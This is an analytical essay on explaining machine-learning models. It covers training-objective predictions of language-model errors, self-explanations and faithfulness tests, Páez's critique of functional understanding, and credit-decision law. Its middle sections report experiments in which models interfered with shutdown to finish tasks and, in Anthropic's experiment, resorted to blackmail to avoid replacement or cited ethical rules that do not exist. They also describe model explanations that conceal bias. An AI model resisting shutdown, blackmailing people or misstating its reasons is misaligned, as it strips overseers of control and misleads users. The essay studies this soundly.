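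Lombrozo and Carey gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories, such as one about Sally, who owns a park with caves. In one version, she enlarges the caves to make them echo. In another, tourists prefer large caves because of the echoes, but Sally notices only that large caves are popular and enlarges hers for that reason. In the last, she enlarges them by accident. Participants judged whether "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" explained why the caves were large. Across all the stories, they accepted explanations of this type 86% of the time when someone had intended the effect, 50% when the effect had mattered without anyone intending it, and 17% when the change was accidental.

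Wright's condition predicts the low figure for accidents but not the 50%, because in the stories with the 50% figure the echoes did lead to the larger caves. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. In a second experiment with such stories, participants agreed 81% of the time that the feature would probably be absent without its effect, yet accepted the explanation only 53% of the time. Acceptance was higher when the process looked like part of a pattern. The explanation was accepted by 81% of people who had first read two similar stories about the same character, compared with 58% of those who read only one story. Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people want the purpose to have played a causal role and the process to be general enough to help with future cases.

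These experiments, mostly with students, measured which explanations people accept, and people could be wrong. Some philosophers also reject Wright's appeal to history. Robert Cummins, for example, defines a part's function as what it currently contributes to a larger system. On his view, pumping blood helps explain how circulation works but not why animals have hearts.

Training is the kind of process Wright had in mind, since a model's parameters have their values because those values reduce the error on the training examples. Explanations can therefore cite the training objective, but they can cite the bank's purpose only if it coincides with that objective. Suppose the bank trained its model to reproduce the decisions of its former loan officers, who refused applicants from one district out of prejudice. The model refuses those applicants because doing so matched the officers' decisions.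 The bank's purpose of screening out likely defaulters doesn't explain these refusals.

People can separate the two kinds of purpose when asked directly. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe told 800 participants about objects whose use had changed, such as metal tubes that a manufacturer made as drinking straws and a whole town now used as wind chimes. Participants rated statements from 0 to 7. The new purpose scored higher than the original as an answer to what the objects were *for* (4.36 to 3.88), but the original purpose scored higher as an explanation of their features (4.92 to 3.09).

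Large language models resemble the tubes. Their developers first train them to predict the next word of a text, and companies then use them to translate contracts or write code. A customer can see what a model is for from its present use, but explaining why it tends to behave as it does requires going back to its training.

### The design stance and the intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One is the *design stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour from its design. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards an alarm clock works out what its components will do under the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them. A chess player usually anticipates a computer's next move this way, by ignoring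 the program's code and asking what a good player who wanted to win would do.

Ignoring the mechanism can improve a prediction. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote the psychologist William James's comparison between Romeo and iron filings. If a barrier separates the filings from a magnet, they press against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. We can predict from his goal that he will reach her by some route, but not from a description of the muscles he used yesterday. The comparison also suggests testing a claim about goals by changing the obstacles or incentives and checking whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

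The design stance is harder to apply to a neural network than to a clock, because nobody designed the steps the network takes from input to output. But developers did choose the training objective, and knowing it lets people predict a surprising amount of the network's behavior.

### Predictions from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, call their approach "teleological". They compare language models to Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and finds them again months later. A biologist who knows this can guess that the bird has a better spatial memory than related species that store less, and experiments confirm it. For language models, McCoy and colleagues start from the training task (predicting the next word), the training data (internet text) and the type of network. They predicted that models would do better on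 common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter less.

The prediction about answers is surprising because it covers tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. In the cipher rot-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one solution. A model that predicts text has to find the output *y* that is most probable given the input *x*. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as finding

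$$\underset{y}{\arg\max}\; P(y \mid x) = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\; P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how common that answer is as text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several candidates remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage.

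Suppose a model is decoding the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" It gives the coded letters a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if the word is "own". But "own" is, say, 1,000 times more likely than "owl" at the end of that sentence. Multiplying these probabilities by the relative likelihood of each word gives 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the model answers "own". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made this mistake.

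McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For several of them, they took 100 sentences from a news site as likely answers, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words to make very unlikely answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell in every comparison:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
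| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The answers in the last task were common or rare words, not sentences. The article-swapping result is less clear than the others because the input and output share most of their text, so an unlikely answer comes with an unlikely input. When McCoy and colleagues varied the likelihood of the input separately, it had a smaller effect than the likelihood of the output. For example, GPT-4 encoded likely sentences into rot-13 with 21% accuracy and unlikely ones with 11%.

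The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, the cipher that Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. Difficulty can't explain this gap, since the same procedure solves all three. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%. Alphabetical sorting is about 150 times more common in internet text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82% and 80%.

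One result fits less well, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, which was by far the most common cipher in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents.

The strongest evidence comes from the models' errors. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences so that the correct answer was odd but close to something more natural, such as "owl" in place of "own". Both models gave the natural version more often than the correct one. This account predicts which wrong answer a model will give, whereas many others could predict only that it will make mistakes on rare material. Some errors need another explanation. With a cipher shift of two, GPT-4 turned "This decision" into "This decryption", even though "decryption" is the less common word.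 It had apparently picked up the topic from the instructions about ciphers.

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem that training rewards a language model for solving, and infer how a good solution would behave. They don't claim that the model calculates the two factors in the equation separately. A network could reach the same behaviour in many ways. Because better prompts can raise accuracy on both easier and harder cases, they say only that some cases are harder than others.

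### Tests on reasoning models

If next-word prediction causes these errors, training a model on something else should reduce them. OpenAI had also trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to solve problems through written reasoning, so researchers could test this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the model's accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

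The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, perhaps because the tasks had become too easy to show it. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When it joined letters from a list of words, its accuracy was 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but second letters took far more reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes before it answers.

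McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their approach because o1-preview had been through both kinds of training. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because they can attribute improvements to training on reasoning and remaining errors to next-word prediction. Unless someone can predict the strength of each influence, almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit. A better test would be to train similar models with different amounts of each objective and compare their errors.

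The objective is also consistent with several possible causes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1-preview might favour likely text whenever it writes, or lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports something like the second in an informal trial with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model decoded a Caesar cipher correctly, but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because the result "does not make sense in English".

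Later work has examined both the prior preference and the missing skill. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks models which shift produced a coded text that contains no useful evidence for any shift, so their answers reflect a preference they already had. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) automatically generates task instructions, which helped more with rare ciphers than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the apparent bias towards common text was an unreliable grasp of the procedure, which the Bayesian argument also requires.

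### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Other purpose-based explanations start from behaviour and infer a goal. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them finishing a set of maths problems. One explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, proposed that the models were trying to finish the maths, because their instructions didn't make clear which order took priority.

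Both explanations attribute a goal to the model, and both fit Palisade's original observation. They imply different behavior when the prompt changes. A model that values its own survival should resist shutdown even when the instructions are clear, and should resist more if shutdown means permanent replacement. A model that is trying to finish its task should stop resisting once the user says the task matters less, or once it has finished.

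Rajamanoharan and Nanda, working at Google DeepMind, ran 1,000 trials of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
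| Request to shut down only after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 trials each. The 7% makes resistance look more common than it was, because the researchers counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clear version of the prompt also changed two things at once. It set the priority, and it told the model which action would count as complying, because Gemini sometimes interpreted the shutdown as requiring no action and did nothing.

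The results are strong evidence against a robust drive to survive in this setting, but they can't exclude a weak one. Even with 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and a different prompt might bring the behaviour back. Palisade's own follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without removing it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's new prompts in their version of the test, those prompts also worked less well than their own. They accept that both sets of results leave room for a mild preference for staying on.

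A commenter on the post thought the experiment missed the main worry, which is that a capable system could resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake, because staying switched on helps with nearly any goal. On this view, the clear prompt showed only that the model gave more weight to an explicit instruction than to this reasoning. A co-author replied that the model's goal in the experiment came from the prompt, and that a user who can set the goal can also set limits on it. He was more worried about goals that a model carries from one situation to another. The commenter answered that the source of the goal hardly matters if each new goal leads to the same behaviour.

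So they largely agreed about what Gemini did but disagreed about whether people can reliably control a model's goals through instructions, a question that prompts can't settle. Another commenter suggested training a goal into a model instead of stating it, and one of the researchers said he would expect more resistance then.

Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which most of the models tested resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. They did so even without an assigned goal, and even after learning that the new model had the same aims. Unfinished work doesn't explain that result as easily as it explains Palisade's, so an explanation that works in one environment may not work in another.

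### Should anyone attribute goals to a model?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. It urges researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

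The shutdown experiments show that researchers can answer much of this criticism and still talk about goals. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran thousands of trials instead of relying on striking examples, and included a control in which the suspected conflict was absent. The complaint about theory is harder to answer, because an experiment can't confirm a hypothesis whose supporters disagree about what it predicts. Their exchange with the commenter was partly about whether resisting shutdown for the sake of a maths task counts as evidence of self-preservation.

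The philosopher John Zerilli takes a more positive view in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), arguing that explanations of a network's decisions can reasonably put intelligibility ahead of a complete account of the computation. People already explain one another's decisions by beliefs and goals. A court, for example, can ask why an official refused a permit without asking what happened in her brain. Zerilli thinks explanations of a machine's decisions can work at the same level.

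The comparison with officials supports using such explanations, but it doesn't show that any particular one is true. An official who says she refused a permit because the building was unsafe commits herself to granting it if the owner makes the building safe. Her explanation is informative because someone can check whether she does. Likewise, attributing a goal to a model is useful only if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in cases the observer hasn't yet seen. "The model wants to do well" doesn't help with this because it fits any outcome.

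### Reasons that the model states

A language model can also explain its own outputs. If a user asks a loan-screening chatbot why it recommended a refusal, it will produce fluent reasons. This explanation is another output of the same model, even though it looks like a first-hand report of the process behind the recommendation. Training a model to write plausible text doesn't ensure that its explanations of itself are correct.

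Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, warn that a model's justification may have no reliable connection to the computation behind its answer. They add that psychologists have found a similar problem in people, who often unknowingly invent plausible reasons for their choices after the fact. Chater and Myers think people cope with this in conversation by probing and cross-examining each other, and they recommend treating AI systems the same way. For example, they suggest asking what the system would say if an assumption changed.

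Their comparison has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. Humans can make some guess at what lies behind each other's stated reasons because they have similar brains and lives, which a chatbot doesn't share. A chatbot may also pass every consistency check and still be unreliable or be deceiving its user. Asking it what it would do under a different assumption only produces another statement that needs checking. Most tests of stated reasons therefore change the assumption and run the model again to see what it does.

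For the loan chatbot, such a test could work as follows:

1. Write pairs of applications that are identical except for one fact, such as the postcode.
2. Run the chatbot many times on both versions, and record how far the approval rate changes.
3. Ask for its reasons each time, and count how often they mention that fact.
4. Repeat this for other facts, and compare each one's effect with how often the reasons cite it.

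Suppose the chatbot approves 70 of 100 applications with one postcode and 40 of 100 with the other, but mentions the postcode in only 3 of its 200 explanations. Changing the applicant's job title shifts the approval rate by only two percentage points, yet 150 explanations mention it. An auditor can discover, without access to the model's parameters, that the explanations misrepresent how much each factor affects the decisions.

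In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) developed a test along these lines. They used a second language model to identify the concepts in a question and write realistic versions with one concept changed. They then compared how much each concept affected the answers with how much the tested model's explanations implied it did. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found that some explanations concealed the bias. On medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

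These tests can expose a false explanation more easily than they can establish a true one. They cover only the facts the tester thought to change, and an edit can alter more than she intended. For example, a different job title may also suggest a different income. Even if the stated reasons include every influential fact in the right proportion, and so correctly describe what the decision depends on, the model might have combined those facts in a way that is missing from its explanation. The tests therefore check behavioural faithfulness, as defined earlier, but not explanatory faithfulness.

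Reasoning models add another kind of stated reason, the text they write before answering. Because this text comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a later justification, but it doesn't always do so. When *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* asked DeepSeek-R1 to encode a message with a Caesar cipher, the model wrote correct intermediate steps and then gave a wrong final answer. A reader who checked only the steps would have expected a correct answer. Users of o1-preview couldn't compare the steps with the answer, because OpenAI showed them how many reasoning tokens the model had used but not the text.

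Rajamanoharan and Nanda used written reasoning more cautiously, as a source of hypotheses. When Gemini failed to comply after the shutdown warning, it typically wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Gemini itself classified the cases, and the researchers checked a sample. They then changed the prompt to remove the conflict, and the resistance disappeared. That experiment supports their explanation far better than the reasoning text alone could.

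The models' written reasons varied more in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Some models wrote that "Self-preservation is critical", some doubted that their replacement really shared their aims, and others cited ethical rules that didn't exist. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from some combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but could not determine how much each contributed.

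## The argument that functional understanding is not enough

People who know what a model is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs can often predict what it will do. In 2019, Páez argued that this knowledge neither explains the model's decisions nor justifies trusting them. Some of his premises count against functional explanations, but others count only against relying on a model's past accuracy, which is a different position and easier to argue against.

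### Three kinds of understanding

Páez describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth but has never thought about how. The man knows why the Earth is warming but, according to Páez, doesn't understand why. He couldn't say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. To answer, he would need some idea of how the atmosphere works.

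Philosophers use the term *objectual understanding* for a grasp of a system's parts and how they depend on one another. Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding why something happened is objectual understanding on a small scale. If Páez is right, nobody can understand why a model rejected a loan application without understanding at least part of the model.

Páez treats functional understanding as a separate, more limited kind of understanding. It is also easier to acquire, and he cites evidence that people often prefer it. In one experiment he cites, Lombrozo and Gwynne found that people generalise a property more readily when they understand it by its function. Páez infers that users with a functional explanation will more easily conclude that similar inputs produce similar decisions. That conclusion can be badly wrong, since a small adversarial perturbation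 of an input can change the model's decision.

Objectual understanding doesn't have to be completely accurate. A subway map distorts distances but still helps passengers if it has the right lines, stations and connections. Páez doesn't require a literal account of every computation, so he can recommend surrogate models despite their inaccuracies.

### The premises and the oracle

His argument against functional explanations has five premises:

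1. A functional explanation covers only a model's purpose and how its decisions vary with its inputs.
2. A good record doesn't justify trusting a model, because patterns in past data may not hold in future data.
3. People who vary a model's inputs and watch its decisions can form only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". Genuine what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.
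4. Methods that aim at functional understanding are more likely to cater to users' preferences and expectations, so they tend to oversimplify and to be biased.
5. Deciding who is to blame for a harmful decision requires knowing why the model made it.

Páez concludes that aiming for functional understanding means partly giving up on explaining why a model does what it does. People who settle for functional understanding trust the model as they would a reliable oracle, "without understanding its mysterious ways".

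The comparison to an oracle fits someone who trusts a model only because it has usually been right. It also fits many purpose-based explanations, since knowing that an oracle's job is to predict harvests is no reason to believe its predictions. It fits statistical explanations less well. Suppose a visitor repeats her question, changing one word at a time, and finds that the oracle predicts famine whenever she mentions the king. She still doesn't know how the oracle works, but she has a reason to distrust it that she might never have found from its record. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in much the same way to find that a classifier relied on the word "Posting".

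The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and Páez gives no experimental evidence for it. It also fits poorly with his other advice. He criticizes AI researchers for building explanations for themselves instead of for users, and he wants surrogate models that their intended users can easily understand. Designing for users could therefore lead to oversimplification in his preferred method too. A partial dependence plot, by contrast, is a functional explanation whose formula does not depend on what anyone wants to hear.

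### Past accuracy and changing data

The second premise is true, but it doesn't support a conclusion about functional explanations in general. Suppose a lender's model favours applicants with a landline because they repaid more often in its training data. The model does well in tests on last year's applicants. Then reliable borrowers start giving up their landlines, and the model rejects many people who would have repaid, a failure that nothing in its earlier results indicated.

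A functional explanation can reveal that a model may fail when its data change. If an analyst changes only the landline entry on 1,000 applications and 200 decisions change, she knows that the model depends on landlines. If she also knows that landlines are disappearing, she can predict a problem. Páez says that confidence in a model under changing data requires at least local objectual understanding, but the analyst can identify this serious risk from inputs and outputs alone.

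Her method works only if she thinks of changing the right thing. That is easy when the input is a form with an entry for landlines, but an image classifier may depend on a pattern nobody has thought to vary. An engineer who could read the network's inner steps might find the pattern without guessing it first. Even then, the engineer would learn only that the model uses the pattern. Predicting when it will stop working also requires knowledge of the world outside the model.

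Páez words his argument more carefully than his conclusion. He writes that reliability "by itself" can't produce trust, and that nobody can assign guilt if past accuracy is "the only information available". Neither statement applies to someone who has both a record of accuracy and a good statistical explanation.

Páez also makes an exception for book and film recommendations. The owners and users of such a system, though not its developers, may be satisfied with accurate results because looking for mechanisms isn't worth the effort. So even in his view, whether functional understanding is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

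### How weak is the inductive base?

The third premise is true of some models but not others. The lender's earlier model had three yes-or-no features, so an analyst can test all eight possible applications and has no need to generalise to untested ones. With 30 such features, even a million trials would cover less than 0.1% of the possible applications.

Random sampling can make the base much stronger than that percentage suggests. If the analyst thinks the model refuses everyone with a past default, and it refuses all 1,000 such applicants she chooses at random, she can be confident that exceptions are rare in the population she sampled. She can't say the same about a different population, so the weakness Páez identifies matters most when the data shift.

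Earlier in the same paper, Páez is more positive about this kind of experimenting. He calls adjusting "a lever, a button or an input variable" a way of beginning to understand how a system works, and he treats being able to bring a system into a desired new state as a sign of understanding. He may mean that experimenting is a start but not enough. If so, it is hard to see why functional understanding is a different kind of understanding rather than an early stage of the same kind.

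### Surrogate models as the remedy

Páez instead proposes understanding a black box through a surrogate model, such as a decision tree. He wants the surrogate to match the original model as closely as possible and its limitations to be fully disclosed, so that users know which inputs it handles accurately and where it fails.

But analysts usually fit surrogates to inputs and outputs. If 1,000 altered applications are a weak basis for a generalisation about the lender's model, they are an equally weak basis for a decision tree fitted to them. LIME is an especially clear example of the difficulty, because Páez classifies it as a functional method even though its explanations are linear approximations, which he lists among the most common surrogate models.

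A surrogate can organise information better than a heatmap, which concerns one image. A tree shows how several features combine and lets its reader work out what would happen in other cases. However, this doesn't make the tree a better guide to the model's inner steps. The auditor's rule about addresses north of the river was also clear, general and easy to apply, but it was wrong about how the bank's model worked. Checking a surrogate against the network's intermediate values could reveal such an error, but that requires looking inside the model.

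Páez acknowledges part of the problem when he writes that surrogates can give "false assurances of comprehensibility". His argument is a reason to prefer explanations that are general, have been tested and state their limits. But surrogates fitted to inputs and outputs are themselves functional explanations, so his argument doesn't show that they avoid the faults of such explanations.

### Understanding as successful use

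Páez comes close to accepting this in *Axe the X in XAI*, which recommends that the field stop talking about explanation and aim for understanding. He now ties understanding to success in using a system. On this view, people understand a model if they can correctly infer what would happen if things were different, or if they can fix it, improve it, profit from it or game it. How much they need to be able to do depends on the context. He also now writes that the relation between a surrogate and its target "should be seen in functional terms".

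He has also become more sceptical about mechanisms. In 2019, he equated a mechanistic understanding of a decision with local objectual understanding of the model. In the later work, he denies that a neural network contains a genuine mechanism, because its units exchange numbers and not physical quantities. This is debatable, because an engineer can change one unit's value while a network is running and see the output change, which is enough for causation on theories that define causes by the effects of interventions. Páez himself says such theories suit machine learning better than theories about physical processes.

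The new standard removes much of the 2019 contrast. Páez quotes the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, who says that the ability to perform well can be "grounded in various alternative ways". So an auditor who has learned to predict a model's decisions in new cases from inputs and outputs alone understands the model to some degree. Under this standard, experiments can test whether functional explanations produce understanding.

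Páez still objects to explanations that cover one decision at a time. An applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation how to change the outcome, but not why the change would work. Small changes to the input can produce a drastically different explanation. Many methods also assume that each feature can change while the others stay the same, but an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her years with her current employer, which might count against her.

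He supports these objections with several experiments:

- Alqaraawi and colleagues found that saliency maps were of very limited help to people trying to anticipate an image classifier's output for new images.
- Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the decisive factor in a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rules improved the first but not the second.
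- Lim, Dey and Avrahami obtained better understanding with rules from decision trees than with counterfactual explanations.

The second experiment is also a problem for Páez's proposal. Rules resemble the surrogates he recommends, but they didn't improve people's ability to predict advice in new situations, which is the measure closest to his definition of understanding. The results show that a clear explanation can leave people no better at prediction, though not that functional explanations always fail. Researchers often don't check for this, and in a survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study.

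Another difficulty is that his main example of a useful surrogate isn't a surrogate. Letham and colleagues built short lists of if-then rules for estimating stroke risk, but they fitted the rules to patient data, not to another model's outputs. The lists are therefore an alternative to a black box. They performed about as well as some more complex models, which supports Rudin's advice to use a readable model in the first place.

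The worry about changing data still applies after the revision. A user's record of success with a surrogate depends on past cases, just as the model's own record does. Páez grants that some contexts need only a very simple tree and can tolerate more "spurious correlations", but those correlations are the most likely to stop holding when the data change.

### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem to solve. Her paper *Against Interpretability*, as summarized by Pedeferri (2021), argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other goals, such as fair and trustworthy systems. Since there may be other ways to reach those goals, she thinks researchers should focus on the goals themselves.

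Reliability is the easiest case for her. A hospital can test a model on patients from other regions and images from other scanners, monitor its errors after introducing it, and withdraw it if they increase. None of this requires knowing how the model works. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls the corresponding strategy in medicine "reliabilism" and compares it with explainable AI and with designing readable models from the start. It holds that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. On this approach, an opaque model that causes neither difficulty needs no further explanation.

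Páez could reply that tests cover only the settings somebody thought to include. A model that works in five hospitals may fail in a sixth with a new type of scanner. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody anticipated, but only after they happen. That delay hardly matters for a film recommender, but in a hospital some patients will already have received a wrong diagnosis.

Monitoring also depends on finding out which decisions were wrong. A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model could wrongly refuse thousands of good applicants without the lender's records showing it. To look for such errors, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, at the risk of losing money, or use a functional explanation to examine what the refusals depend on.

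Krishnan also argues that the causes of an output aren't the same as a justification for it, a point that applies to mechanistic explanations too. She says that answering a "why" question by describing a network's computation is like a person answering by describing their neurons firing. Even a complete and accurate trace of the computation behind a loan refusal might leave the applicant unable to judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

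The applicant still has a complaint, because a model that is right 95% of the time can be wrong about her, and its overall accuracy doesn't help her show that it was wrong. This is the strongest support for Páez's premise about accountability, and two legal systems have had to decide what applicants like her are entitled to know.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

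A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had classified her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score to CK and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to this information, her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision it was meant to explain.

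An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned to her, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned, much as Páez does, that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. But the Court also held that neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail would be enough, because neither would be a concise and intelligible explanation.

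According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company could, for example, give an appropriate explanation by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and so a functional one. The ruling therefore supports Páez's claim that people need reasons, but not his claim that purely functional understanding hinders legal accountability.

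The explanation still has to be true, and CK's case shows why someone must be able to check it. She had reason to be suspicious because the score she received was inconsistent with the refusal. A false but plausible score might have gone unnoticed. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official could then rerun the assessment with altered data and compare the results with the company's explanation. The official would need access to the model but might not need to understand its inner steps.

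### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how these rules apply to complex algorithms.

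Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a credit decision just by stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. "Our model screens out likely defaulters" would presumably fail too, because it gives no reason specific to the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but under the official commentary the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

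Making the list accurate is difficult. Shapley values based on conditional averages, for instance, can assign importance to a postcode that the model never uses, so a lender that copied its reasons from them could give an applicant a false one. The CFPB warned about this type of risk in a note to its 2022 circular, saying that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders can't rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately reflect their own.

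The 2022 circular also said that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. This weakens Páez's claim that nobody can decide guilt without understanding the decision, because a rule can hold the lender responsible for giving inaccurate reasons whether or not anyone understands the model. Such a rule settles who is liable, but not what went wrong or how to prevent it from happening again.

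The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It said it wanted to reduce enforcement and to issue guidance only where it was necessary and lowered the burden on companies. In the notice, the CFPB did not dispute the warning about approximate explanations, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". NCLC also lists *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as withdrawn.

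The trade publication National Mortgage Professional has since reported a replacement. According to its article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the Bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026, restating the duty to give specific and accurate reasons. The report may be mistaken, since that number differs by one digit from the 2022 circular's and the described content is much the same.

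The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on either circular. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes: the end of the "effects test" for discrimination, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. None of them removes the duty. A lender that uses approximate explanations in its refusal letters therefore still has to give accurate reasons, even without the Bureau's warning that it must be able to validate them.

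## What input–output relations leave open about the mechanism

A lender can check the reasons it gives for refusing a loan by submitting altered applications to its model, without examining the model's parameters. Even if it tested every possible input, it could not tell which mechanism produces the decisions, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. In practice, it cannot learn the whole input–output relation either, because a model with many features has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. The difference between equivalent mechanisms may not matter to the lender, but the untested inputs could, because a new application may be unlike any it has tried.

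### Two ways to add hours

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and compared two that had learned to do so perfectly. In this kind of addition, the total starts again from zero each time it reaches 59, much as a clock starts again at 12, so that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Both networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock, but they seemed to combine them differently.

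One network appeared to add angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

The other network used a method called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of a straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is near the centre of the dial, in the direction of 15°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 on the dial has its midpoint somewhere on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the exact centre whatever their sum. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

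Each network gives every candidate answer *c* a score and picks the highest. For a single circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

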